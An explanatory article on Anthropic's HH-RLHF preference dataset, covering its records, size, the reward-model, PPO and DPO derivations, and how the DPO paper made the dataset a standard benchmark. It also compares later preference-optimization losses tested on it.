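# Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset as the standard test for preference-optimization research

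## What HH-RLHF contains and how models are trained on it

HH-RLHF is a public dataset of about 170,000 human choices between two replies from an AI assistant. The AI company Anthropic released it in 2022. HH stands for "helpful and harmless", the two qualities on which people judged the replies. RLHF stands for "reinforcement learning from human feedback", the family of training methods for which Anthropic gathered the data. Many researchers call the dataset "Anthropic HH". *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected the comparisons and trained assistants on them.

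After its initial training, a language model can predict how a text continues, but that does not yet make it a good assistant. Developers usually train it further in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example replies. In preference optimization, it learns from preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two replies, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that such pairs are often easier to collect than expert examples. HH-RLHF provides a large number of them for free, so researchers often test new preference-optimization methods on it.

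### One record

Each record in HH-RLHF contains a dialogue between a person and an assistant, two candidates for the assistant's final reply, and one crowdworker's choice between them. Everything before the final reply counts as the prompt. The file stores each dialogue twice, once with the chosen reply and once with the rejected one.

*Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr et al., 2024), an audit of the dataset, reproduces a record in which a user poses as a detective without leads and asks whom to frame for a murder. The user then proposes a homeless man already in jail for being drunk in public. One candidate reply asks whether the user has any homeless friends to pick instead. The other suggests accusing the man of an earlier killing too. The dataset marks the reply about homeless friends as chosen because, in the harmless part, "chosen" means only the less harmful of the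 two.

For the helpful part, crowdworkers asked Anthropic's models for help with any text-based task and at each turn picked the more helpful and honest of two replies. For the harmless part, they tried to provoke the models into harmful replies and at each turn picked the more harmful of the two replies, which became the rejected reply in the dataset.

The conversation then continued from the reply the worker picked, so the prompt of a later harmless record tends to contain earlier assistant replies that a worker picked for being bad. A typical conversation yielded about four comparisons, so many records share an opening.

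In each comparison, workers judged either helpfulness or harm, not both. Anthropic's follow-up paper, *Constitutional AI* (2022), states that the company collected the two kinds of data separately and that workers judged according to the task they were given. *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), a paper on training across several machines, combines these separate judgments when it describes the chosen reply as "more helpful and less harmful".

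The labels are also noisy. Bai and colleagues did not define "helpful" or "harmful" for the crowdworkers, but let them follow their own intuitions. The interface recorded how strongly a worker preferred a reply, but the researchers used this only to drop the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. When Anthropic's researchers labelled a sample themselves, they agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, while chance agreement would be 50%.

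Nearly all the replies came from models with 52 billion parameters. Bai and colleagues first used a model trained to behave as if its prompt contained a set of example dialogues. In the second phase, that model wrote several replies, most often 16, and they kept the ones that a scoring model rated highest. In the third phase, which covered the last five weeks or so, they used models trained on the feedback. The three phases produced 44,000, 52,000 and 22,000 helpful comparisons, respectively. The first phase also produced 42,000 harmless comparisons and the second only 2,000, so the harmless part mostly shows Anthropic's least refined assistant.

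### How large it is

Chehbouni and colleagues counted the pairs and measured their length in tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. The harmless row below was calculated by subtraction from their other figures, and the lengths are averages over the training pairs.

| Part | Training pairs | Test pairs | Prompt (tokens) | Chosen reply (tokens) | Rejected reply (tokens) |
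|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 118,263 | 6,240 | 167 | 85 | 77 |
| Harmless | 42,537 | 2,312 | 119 | 39 | 50 |
| Whole dataset | 160,800 | 8,552 | 155 | 73 | 70 |

The helpful part makes up roughly 73% of the pairs. Chosen replies are on average longer than rejected ones in the helpful part and shorter in the harmless part, so the two parts give a model opposite training signals about length.

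Reported sizes vary, partly because papers count the pairs differently. The DPO paper's figure of 170,000 combines the training and test pairs, while *Better Language Model-Based Judging Reward Modeling through Scaling Comprehension Boundaries* (2025) lists them separately, as roughly 161,000 and 8,550. Other papers use different versions of the data. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) uses a cleaned copy with about 112,000 training and 12,500 test pairs, and *Suan* (2026), a paper on safety training, keeps 50,000 pairs. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) reports 70,781 training pairs after a cut at 512 tokens, and just under half of those are helpful. Two papers that report results "on HH-RLHF" may therefore have trained on quite different mixtures.

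### From choices to a reward

To learn from the pairs, a training method needs some account of how quality leads to choices. Nearly all work on HH-RLHF uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. Write $x$ for the prompt and $y_1$, $y_2$ for two replies. The model assumes that each reply has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, the reward, and that the probability of someone preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

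$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the probability, because it depends only on their difference.

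Nobody can observe the hidden reward, so developers train a reward model to estimate it. This is usually a copy of the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Write $y_w$ for the chosen reply (the winner), $y_l$ for the rejected one (the loser) and $\phi$ for the reward model's parameters. Training minimizes the loss

$$L_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

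where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all pairs. The loss is small when the reward model puts chosen replies well above rejected ones. Bai and colleagues compared the resulting probabilities with choices they had held back from training. For reward models trained on helpful data alone the match was very good; models trained on both parts were slightly under-confident.

With a reward model in hand, developers train the assistant to write replies that score well, but with a penalty for straying from where it started:

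$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The symbol $\pi$ is the model in training, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it gives reply $y$ to prompt $x$. The average is now over replies that $\pi$ generates. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is frozen and is usually the SFT model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much $\pi$ differs from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. It is the average of $\log[\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)]$ over the replies of $\pi$, and it is zero when the models are identical. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly this difference is penalized. The penalty keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring replies.

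Researchers usually optimize this objective with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method. The model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and PPO makes high-scoring replies more likely. Bai and colleagues used PPO with a penalty weight of only 0.001 and suspected that the penalty was unnecessary. Notation differs between papers. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) writes $1/\eta$ for $\beta$, so its $\eta = 10$ corresponds to a $\beta$ of 0.1.

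### How DPO removes the reward model

PPO takes a lot of compute because it has to run several models and generate new text throughout training. Rafailov and colleagues introduced Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which starts from the same objective but derives a loss that requires neither a separate reward model nor generating text during training.

1. For any reward $r$, the objective has an exact solution:

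   $$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best model, $\pi^*$, takes the reference model's probabilities and raises those of high-reward replies. $Z(x)$ is the sum over all possible replies that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing the objective by $-\beta$ and rearranging turns the problem into minimizing the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, minus $\log Z(x)$. Since $\log Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two models are the same, the solution is $\pi = \pi^*$.

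2. This solution is of little direct use, because summing over every possible reply is hopelessly expensive. But taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

   $$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

3. Put this into the Bradley-Terry formula. Both replies answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same term $\beta \log Z(x)$, and it cancels in the difference.

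4. Replace the unknown $\pi^*$ with the model in training, $\pi_\theta$ (with $\theta$ for its parameters), and make the choices in the dataset as probable as possible:

   $$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\, h_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta\, h_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $h_\theta(x,y) = \log[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)]$ is the log-probability ratio of a reply. It is positive when the model in training assigns the reply a higher probability than the reference model does, and negative when it assigns a lower one.

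This is the reward-model loss with the reward model's score replaced by $\beta$ times a log-probability ratio. In *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of a book on RLHF, Lambert explains that DPO still learns a reward model, which is implicit in the language model, and warns that people often misunderstand this.

DPO uses four numbers for each pair, the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected replies under the model being trained and under the reference model. Experiments therefore take little compute. Chehbouni and colleagues trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters with one pass of SFT over the chosen replies and two passes of DPO, and each run took about four hours on four A100 GPUs.

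The derivation establishes which model would be best under the Bradley-Terry assumption, but it does not guarantee that training on a fixed set of pairs will find that model. DPO also ideally uses pairs of replies generated by the reference model. Researchers outside Anthropic cannot do this with HH-RLHF, because their reference model did not generate its replies. Rafailov and colleagues instead fine-tuned a public model on the chosen replies and used the result as the reference.

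### A worked example

For example, a model could be trained on one pair with $\beta$ set to 0.1, the default that Rafailov and colleagues used. At the start of training, the model and the reference model are identical, so both log-probability ratios are 0. The predicted probability that the chosen reply is preferred is therefore 0.5, and the loss is $-\ln 0.5$, or about 0.69.

Suppose that after some training the log ratio is +2 for the chosen reply and −3 for the rejected one. The model now assigns the chosen reply about 7.4 times the probability that the reference does, and the rejected reply about a twentieth. These changes are totals over a whole reply. The average chosen reply has 73 tokens, so a log ratio of +2 raises each token's probability by less than 3% on average.

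The implicit rewards are 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 and 0.1 × (−3) = −0.3, so the margin is 0.5. The logistic function turns this margin into a predicted preference of 0.62, and the loss is $-\log 0.62$, about 0.47.

DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two ratios, so ratios of −1 and −6 would give the same margin and the same loss, even though the model would have become less likely to write either reply. According to Lambert, the probabilities of both replies do tend to fall in practice, with the rejected one falling further.

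With the same ratios and $\beta$ raised from 0.1 to 0.5, the margin is 2.5, the predicted preference is 0.92 and the loss is 0.08. The pair then has almost no further effect on training, and the model stays closer to the reference. DPO weights each pair by the probability that the model assigns to the wrong choice. This weight is 0.5 at the start and 0.38 in the example with $\beta$ at 0.1, and it would be 0.62 if the model had favoured the rejected reply by the same margin. Rafailov and colleagues also tried raising the chosen reply's probability and lowering the rejected one's without this weighting, and the model summarised forum posts by repeating one word over and over.

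### Five choices in every experiment

The dataset and the formulas still leave a lot open. Anyone who runs an experiment on HH-RLHF and reports a win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the trained model's reply to some other reply, has to settle five things:

- The training method. This may be DPO, PPO, plain SFT on the chosen replies, or whatever new method the paper proposes.
- The preparation of the dialogues. Rafailov and colleagues tested only on dialogues with one human message and one assistant reply. *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* keeps the last 300 characters of each dialogue and gives each of its five training agents 120 pairs.
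- The base model. The DPO paper used Pythia-2.8B, a small public model. Chehbouni and colleagues added GPT-2 large and OPT 2.7B, and deliberately stayed with older models that had not been through much safety training. Cho and Sun started from Gemma-2B-IT, and *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) from the larger and newer Qwen3-8B-Base.
- The judge. Rafailov and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4 which of two replies was more helpful. Bai and colleagues had asked crowdworkers. Some papers use a reward model's scores instead.
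- The comparison reply. In the DPO paper it was the chosen reply from the test record, so a win rate of 50% there means that GPT-4 liked the model's replies as often as the ones crowdworkers had picked for Anthropic. Bai and colleagues measured their assistants against their own starting model. The same assistant can score very differently against the two, and a win rate means little until the reader knows which one it faced.

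## How the DPO paper made the dataset a default

HH-RLHF was public for more than a year before the DPO paper came out. Bai and colleagues submitted their paper, with a link to the data, on 12 April 2022, and Rafailov and colleagues released theirs in May 2023. In the meantime, some groups outside Anthropic used the data to reproduce the company's procedure, which was to train a reward model and then run PPO.

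One of these groups, Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues (2023), built trlX, an open-source library for RLHF, and used it to train models with between 160 million and 20 billion parameters on the helpful part of the dataset. They first fine-tuned the models to imitate the chosen replies (SFT), then trained them with PPO against a reward model that matched the crowdworkers' choices on 72% of test pairs. Human annotators preferred the PPO models to SFT models of the same size at least 60% of the time. However, PPO worked only with large batches, and the models overfitted heavily to the reward model if training ran too long or the KL penalty was too weak. The team published its models, and Rafailov and colleagues later used one of the PPO models as a baseline for DPO.

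### The dialogue experiment

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks. In the first, a model continued film reviews in a positive tone, and in the second it summarised posts from the website Reddit. The third was dialogue, with HH-RLHF as the data. For the summaries they could start from a public model that someone had already fine-tuned on human-written ones. HH-RLHF came with no such model, so they had to make their own, and the experiment ran as follows:

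1. They took Pythia-2.8B, which had been through no training beyond predicting text.
2. They fine-tuned it on the chosen replies alone. The paper calls the result Preferred-FT. It served as the reference model and also as a baseline.
3. They trained this model with DPO, using a β of 0.1 and batches of 64 pairs. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, rose from zero to one millionth over the first 150 steps and then stayed there.
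4. The trained model answered the test prompts that consist of a single human message. They repeated this at several sampling temperatures. A temperature of 0 makes a model always pick the likeliest next token, and higher values make its choices more random.
5. GPT-4 saw each reply next to the chosen reply from the dataset, in random order. It had to compare the two in one sentence and then name the more helpful one.

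The paper compares DPO with four alternatives. The first and simplest is the original Pythia-2.8B with two example dialogues in its prompt and no further training. The second is Preferred-FT. The third, "best of 128", generates 128 replies to each prompt with Preferred-FT, scores them with a reward model trained on the preference pairs, and keeps only the highest-scoring one. The fourth is a PPO model with about 6 billion parameters from the trlX project. Rafailov and colleagues left out the method that had produced endless repetitions in the summary task because its dialogue replies were also mostly meaningless.

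DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose replies beat the dataset's chosen replies. It did as well as best of 128 or better, with each method at its best temperature. Best of 128 is a strong baseline but impractical, because it requires generating 128 replies for every answer. Rafailov and colleagues also tested the best-of-N method with 1, 4, 16 and 64 samples and found that the gains levelled off somewhere between 64 and 128.

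DPO's lead over the chosen replies was fairly stable across temperatures. Its win rate peaked early in training and then slipped a little. Rafailov and colleagues ask whether the decline was over-optimization, in which a model gets better at satisfying the learned reward while its replies get worse, but leave the question open.

A model with 2.8 billion parameters beat the chosen replies, which came from Anthropic models with 52 billion. One likely reason is that GPT-4 judged only helpfulness, while the test prompts came from both parts of the dataset. In the harmless part, crowdworkers often chose a reply that did not answer the question at all.

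### The missing PPO result

The paper's abstract states that DPO matches or improves on existing methods in single-turn dialogue. PPO was the most important of those methods, but the dialogue experiment has no working PPO model. Rafailov and colleagues could not find any prompt or temperature at which the public PPO model did better than the base Pythia-2.8B. They therefore treated best of 128 as a rough stand-in for PPO, because both methods optimize the same reward and their results had been fairly close in the summary task.

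The direct evidence that DPO outperforms PPO comes from the other two tasks. In the summary task, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. When people compared the two methods' summaries, they preferred DPO's 58% of the time. Rafailov and colleagues also used the summary task to check GPT-4's verdicts against human judges.

Havrilla and colleagues had better results with PPO on much the same data, but the two papers do not contradict each other, because they made different comparisons. The trlX annotators compared each PPO model with an SFT model of the same size. In the DPO paper, GPT-4 compared each model's replies with the chosen replies in the dataset. Havrilla and colleagues also note that larger models did fairly well with prompting alone, which fits what Rafailov and colleagues saw. The failed baseline is weak evidence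 about PPO as a method, since it shows only that one published PPO model did badly in one test.

The DPO paper plots its dialogue win rates but does not list the numbers. *Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow* (2026) gives an idea of their size because its set-up is nearly the same. It also fine-tunes Pythia-2.8B on the chosen replies and uses GPT-4 as the judge. It trains on a preprocessed version of the data with 112,000 pairs.

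| Method | Win rate against the chosen replies |
|---|---|
| SFT on the chosen replies | 46.2% |
| PPO | 45.5% |
| Best of several samples | 49.0% |
| DPO | 51.5% |
| Value Gradient Flow, the paper's new method | 59.0% |

DPO is again the only older method above 50%, but barely. If the test used 500 prompts, which is a plausible number, the standard error of a win rate near 50% would be a little over two percentage points, which is more than DPO's lead over the chosen replies. PPO again fails to improve on its starting point. These baseline figures, like those in the DPO paper, come from researchers promoting a rival method, who have less reason to spend weeks tuning PPO than someone who wants it to win.

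The table also shows why the test suits researchers with a new method. The best-known baseline scores near 50%, well below the maximum, so a modest improvement to a small model can show up as a clear gain.

### Why others copied it

Other methods had tried to replace PPO with something simpler before DPO. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert identifies SLiC-HF as the first, though it never caught on, for reasons Lambert finds hard to untangle. *RRHF* (2023), which trains a model by having it rank replies, came out a month before DPO. DPO stood out partly because its derivation ties a simple loss to the same objective as PPO, and partly because it took little work to try.

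PPO spends much of its time generating replies, which Havrilla and colleagues found could take up to ten times as long as training on them. They also describe reinforcement learning as notoriously sensitive to its settings, so one good run may require many trial runs. DPO skips the generation step, and its loss fits into four lines of code (shown in *Lecture 6* on the website of Lambert's book).

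Rafailov and colleagues also released the code for their experiments. It can train almost any language model in the standard format of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models and datasets. The instructions include one complete example, which trains Pythia-2.8B on HH-RLHF. One command downloads the data and runs SFT, and a second starts DPO from the saved model. On four 80 GB A100 GPUs, SFT takes about an hour and a half and DPO about two and three quarter hours. The total is about 17 GPU-hours, which a university group can afford.

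Anyone with a new loss function could replace a few lines of this code and run the example again, with DPO as a ready-made baseline. The repository received 2,876 stars (bookmarks) on GitHub in roughly its first two years. Some later methods build directly on it. One is rycolab's *ODPO*, which adds an offset to DPO and lets the user switch to the new loss by changing one setting. But ODPO's published tasks are sentiment, toxicity and summarization, so projects that reused the code did not always use HH-RLHF.

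Havrilla and colleagues wrote in 2023 that a lack of open training software and open datasets had held back academic work on RLHF. HH-RLHF was free, contained real human choices, and had about 160,000 training pairs, which was enough for models of this size. Chehbouni and colleagues describe it as the first open-source dataset built around helpfulness and harmlessness.

HH-RLHF also contains everything the experiment needs. The chosen replies are used for SFT and the pairs for DPO. The test prompts provide the questions, and the model's answers are compared with the chosen test replies. Rafailov and colleagues had fine-tuned on the chosen replies only because they had no better starting model, but this workaround meant that later researchers could run a complete experiment with one download and no new data. Later users could even skip SFT, because someone had uploaded a Pythia-2.8B model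 already fine-tuned on HH-RLHF to Hugging Face. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) starts from this model.

DPO's modest need for computing power was a large part of its appeal from early on. *Outstanding Research Without Massive Compute*, a letter published by the online education company DeepLearning.AI, praises the paper as the work of researchers without a large company's hardware, and its writer felt like giving them a standing ovation.

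Other software now comes with the dataset built in. The first example in Thinking Machines' *DPO guide*, the manual for the AI company's training service, is a command that trains a one-billion-parameter Llama model on HH-RLHF with a β of 0.1, so newcomers who run it start with that dataset. Changing one word of the command switches to either of two newer datasets. The guide reports that after 50 steps the loss is 0.684, barely below the 0.693 of a model that has learned nothing, and the model ranks the chosen reply higher in 57% of pairs.

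Once enough researchers had used DPO with HH-RLHF, the pairing's popularity became a reason to use it again. Chehbouni and colleagues, who are critical of the dataset, trained their models with DPO because earlier work had reported that it outperformed other methods on HH-RLHF. They searched for better batch sizes and learning rates and ended up with the ones in the DPO paper. A researcher who uses a different setup has to explain why and rerun all the baselines.

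### How many people use it

The same audit has the best survey of the dataset's use. In 2024 Chehbouni and colleagues reported that Anthropic's paper, by Bai and colleagues, had been cited more than 1,000 times, and that more than 200 models on Hugging Face listed HH-RLHF as training data. The paper had about 4,100 citations in a 2026 listing that used Semantic Scholar's figure.

Citations are a poor measure of how many people train on the data, because the paper reports a lot besides the dataset and many authors cite it simply as an early example of RLHF. Chehbouni and colleagues therefore looked at how 100 of the citing papers used it. Fewer than half were about safety. Most used the dataset as a benchmark for optimizing models on human preferences or cited the work as background. The auditors did not separate these two groups, so it is unknown how many papers ran experiments on HH-RLHF.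 The sample also leans towards well-known papers, because the auditors took those Google Scholar ranked most relevant, and its ranking favours highly cited papers and prominent venues.

Even so, the survey shows that the dataset's purpose changed. Anthropic collected the data to make an assistant more helpful and less harmful, but many of the researchers who adopted it wanted to compare training methods, and any large set of human choices would have worked for that. Chehbouni and colleagues call this pattern intriguing.

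The DPO paper did not cause all of this use. The audit's first example of a paper using the dataset as an optimization benchmark is *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment* (PRO), which appeared in June 2023. That was only a month after DPO, so PRO's experiments were probably under way before DPO was known. PRO trains a model to rank several replies to the same prompt in the order people would. Later papers have reused its filtered version of HH-RLHF. *DEFT* (2026) still uses it, along with an extended version in which ChatGPT supplies a third reply to each prompt.

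The DPO paper's influence is easiest to see in the experimental details that later authors copied: Pythia-2.8B, SFT on the chosen replies, batches of 64 and a learning rate of one millionth. This combination points to the DPO paper as the source, and many authors name it. The choice of dataset alone would be weaker evidence, because a researcher might pick a well-known dataset for many reasons.

### The same experiment in 2026

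Three years later, researchers were still running the experiment with few changes. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space*, from March 2026, keeps the DPO paper's model, batch size, learning rate, recommended β and sampling temperature of 1 for dialogue. It uses GPT-5-mini instead of GPT-4 to compare the replies with both the dataset's chosen replies and the SFT model's.

*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (June 2026) tests which preference pairs are worth using and keeps the rest of the recipe fixed. It fine-tunes Pythia-2.8B on the chosen replies, then runs DPO with identical settings on pairs selected by the new method and on a benchmark selection. A judge compares each resulting model's replies with the chosen replies in the test set, and a tie counts as half a win. Each DPO run took about an hour on four GPUs. The familiar set-up helps because readers already know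 roughly what DPO achieves on it, though the results apply directly only to one small model and one dataset.

Other papers keep the data but change more of the procedure. *TPMM-DPO* (May 2026) trains and tests mainly on the helpful part, and swaps the chosen and rejected replies in some pairs to test how well its method handles wrong labels. It also uses 1,000 examples from UltraFeedback, a newer dataset, to test whether the results hold on unfamiliar material.

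Authors often justify choosing HH-RLHF by its popularity. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* calls it "a standard benchmark for alignment research", and *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* counts it among the most widely used. In October 2026, the survey *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* still put it first in its list of well-known preference datasets.

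### Assistants trained on newer data

People who wanted to build a good assistant, rather than compare methods, soon turned to other datasets. At first it was unclear whether DPO would help them much. Lambert's book describes a short delay after May 2023 while people worked out which data and settings suited DPO and, most importantly, learned that it needed surprisingly low learning rates. Late that year, the Interconnects newsletter article *RLHF progress* called the argument over DPO one of the longest-running in the field since June.

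Two families of models did much to establish DPO. Hugging Face released Zephyr-β, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, in October 2023, and Lambert credits it with starting the wave of popular models trained with DPO. The Allen Institute for AI followed with Tülu 2, which scaled DPO to 70 billion parameters. Both used preference data from UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 rated replies from many models. Meta and Nvidia later used DPO or a variant of it to train Llama 3 Instruct and Nemotron-4 340B.

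From then on, developers used DPO with newer data and larger models to train assistants that people used, while researchers treated it as the baseline to beat on HH-RLHF, usually with a model of a few billion parameters. Some papers now report results from both kinds of setup. The March 2026 paper on sharpness-aware training, for instance, runs Pythia-2.8B on HH-RLHF and Mistral-7B, the base model of Zephyr-β, on UltraFeedback. It takes its settings for the second experiment from the Alignment Handbook, Hugging Face's published collection of training recipes, rather than from the DPO paper.

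## Rival training methods compared on the dataset

After DPO became the baseline on HH-RLHF, researchers began to propose changes to its loss, and many tested them with the DPO paper's Pythia-2.8B experiment. Each change targets a supposed fault in DPO, such as its fixed β or its treatment of every preference label as correct. The gains are typically a few percentage points of win rate, so the result of a comparison depends heavily on how well the researchers tuned the DPO baseline.

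### A β that changes from batch to batch

In DPO, β controls how close the model stays to the reference model, and its value is the same for every pair. In *β-DPO*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) argue that the best value depends on how different the two replies are. They trained on the original HH-RLHF, where the replies are often of similar quality, and on a version with a wider gap, in which a fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B had written all the rejected replies. With Pythia-1.4B, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the win rate on the original pairs from 42% to 33%, while a higher β helped on the wide-gap pairs.

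Their method measures the gap with DPO's own implicit reward. With $h_\theta$ for the log-probability ratio, as before, the gap for pair $i$ is

$$M_i = \beta_0\,\big[h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)\big]$$

and the β for a whole batch is

$$\beta_{\text{batch}} = \big[1 + \alpha\,(\bar{M} - M_0)\big]\,\beta_0$$

Here $\beta_0$ is the usual 0.1, $\bar{M}$ is the average gap in the batch, $M_0$ is a running average over earlier batches, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly β responds. If $\alpha$ is 0.6 and a batch has an average gap of 0.8 against a running average of 0.3, β rises to 0.13. Batches full of easy pairs therefore change the model less.

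The method also drops a fifth of each batch, choosing the pairs to keep at random but favouring those with a gap near the running average. Wu and colleagues reason that a pair with a very large gap teaches the model little, while a strongly negative gap may mean the label is wrong.

They trained Pythia models of several sizes and had GPT-4 compare the replies with the dataset's chosen ones:

| Training | Pythia-410M | Pythia-2.8B |
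|---|---|---|
| DPO | 26.2% | 51.5% |
| DPO with filtering only | 29.0% | 53.4% |
| DPO with varying β only | 27.2% | 55.2% |
| β-DPO (both changes) | 30.2% | 57.1% |

Filtering helped the small model more, and varying β helped the larger one more. Setting a separate β for each pair worked badly. On a mixture with 40% wide-gap pairs, its win rate was 17%, compared with 29% for plain DPO and 35% for the batch-level version, because a few extreme pairs received extreme values of β.

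Wu and colleagues also report that DPO's win rate fell to 25% as the sampling temperature rose from 0 to 1, while β-DPO's held at 54%. They do not make clear whether they measured this on dialogue or on their second task, summarizing Reddit posts. If it was dialogue, their DPO baseline behaved quite differently from Rafailov and colleagues' DPO model, which kept a fairly stable lead across temperatures.

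Besides the Reddit posts, the β-DPO paper tests larger models on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 questions on which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with its own. β-DPO raised the length-corrected score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 40.4% to 43.4%.

### Losses without an implicit reward

Hu, He and Wipf (2024), a group at Amazon Web Services, objected to the derivation of DPO itself in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*. The problem they describe arises with data like HH-RLHF, where each pair has a single label. The DPO loss on such a pair keeps falling as the margin between the two replies grows, so a model that minimized it exactly would never give the rejected reply, regardless of the reference model or the value of β. In practice the reference model still matters, because developers stop training long before that point. But stopping early restricts the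 training, and the proof that DPO solves the same problem as reinforcement learning assumes that training is unrestricted.

They also prove two weaknesses that DPO shares with a wide family of similar losses:

- Suppose the reference model is already ideal on some prompts and poor on others. Under mild assumptions, any loss in the family that improves the poor prompts also makes the model worse on the good ones.
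- As β approaches zero, DPO does not arrive at a model that gives replies in proportion to how much people like them. It arrives at a model that always gives the single most popular reply.

They illustrated the second weakness with a toy problem. There were three possible replies, with ideal probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With a tiny β, DPO put all the probability on the first reply, while their own loss recovered the ideal mixture. They call this loss TYPO, for "tame your preference optimization":

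$$L_{\mathrm{TYPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}\right)\right] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The first term is the DPO loss with β set to 1 and the reference model removed. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, trains the model to imitate replies sampled from the reference model, so good replies from that model remain direct training targets.

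Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, renamed the approach EXPO and added a second loss. Write $p_\theta$ for the chosen reply's share of the probability that the model gives to the two replies together, and $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the same share under the reference model. The new loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{EXPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(p_\theta - [\lambda\, p_{\mathrm{ref}} + (1-\lambda)]\big)^2\Big]$$

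If the reference model assigns both replies the same probability and $\lambda$ is 0.2, the target for $p_\theta$ is 0.9. Unlike DPO's loss, this one gives training a point at which to stop. However, EXPO is guaranteed to recover people's true preferences only if the data show how often people prefer each reply. HH-RLHF has a single label per pair, which can't show this, so it doesn't meet EXPO's assumptions or DPO's.

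The only evidence for TYPO outside toy problems came from HH-RLHF. Hu, He and Wipf followed the DPO paper's recipe to train Pythia-2.8B separately with TYPO, DPO and one other older loss. GPT-4 compared each model's replies with the dataset's chosen ones, but the win rates appear only in a chart. The EXPO paper adds film reviews as a second dataset. Its HH-RLHF win rates also appear only in a chart, with both EXPO losses ahead of DPO, but it does give numbers for how varied the replies on HH-RLHF were. When each model answered every prompt 25 times, 29% of the two-word sequences from DPO were distinct, compared with 33% and 35% for the two EXPO losses.

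On AlpacaEval 2, DPO and EXPO gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model almost the same raw win rate, 14.62% and 14.64%. EXPO led only after the correction for length, by 20.3% to 16.7%. Hu and colleagues can therefore claim that EXPO produces shorter answers that are preferred about as often, a smaller advance than the theory might suggest.

### Fewer settings to tune

Another line of work tries to make DPO simpler still. SimPO, a method from 2024, drops the reference model and divides each reply's log-probability by its length in tokens, written $|y|$:

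$$L_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

The new setting $\gamma$ is the margin by which the chosen reply should win. SimPO saves memory because only one model has to run, but developers now have two numbers to tune. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *SimPER*, found that its results varied a lot with $\gamma$ from one model to the next. Their own loss has neither number:

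$$L_{\mathrm{SimPER}} = -\exp\left(\frac{1}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\right) + \exp\left(\frac{1}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\right)$$

Each exponential is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the reply's tokens. If this mean is 0.5 for the chosen reply and 0.4 for the rejected one, the loss is −0.1. Training raises the chosen reply's mean and lowers the rejected reply's. Researchers must still choose the learning rate, batch size and length of training, so "without hyperparameters" in the paper's title refers only to the loss.

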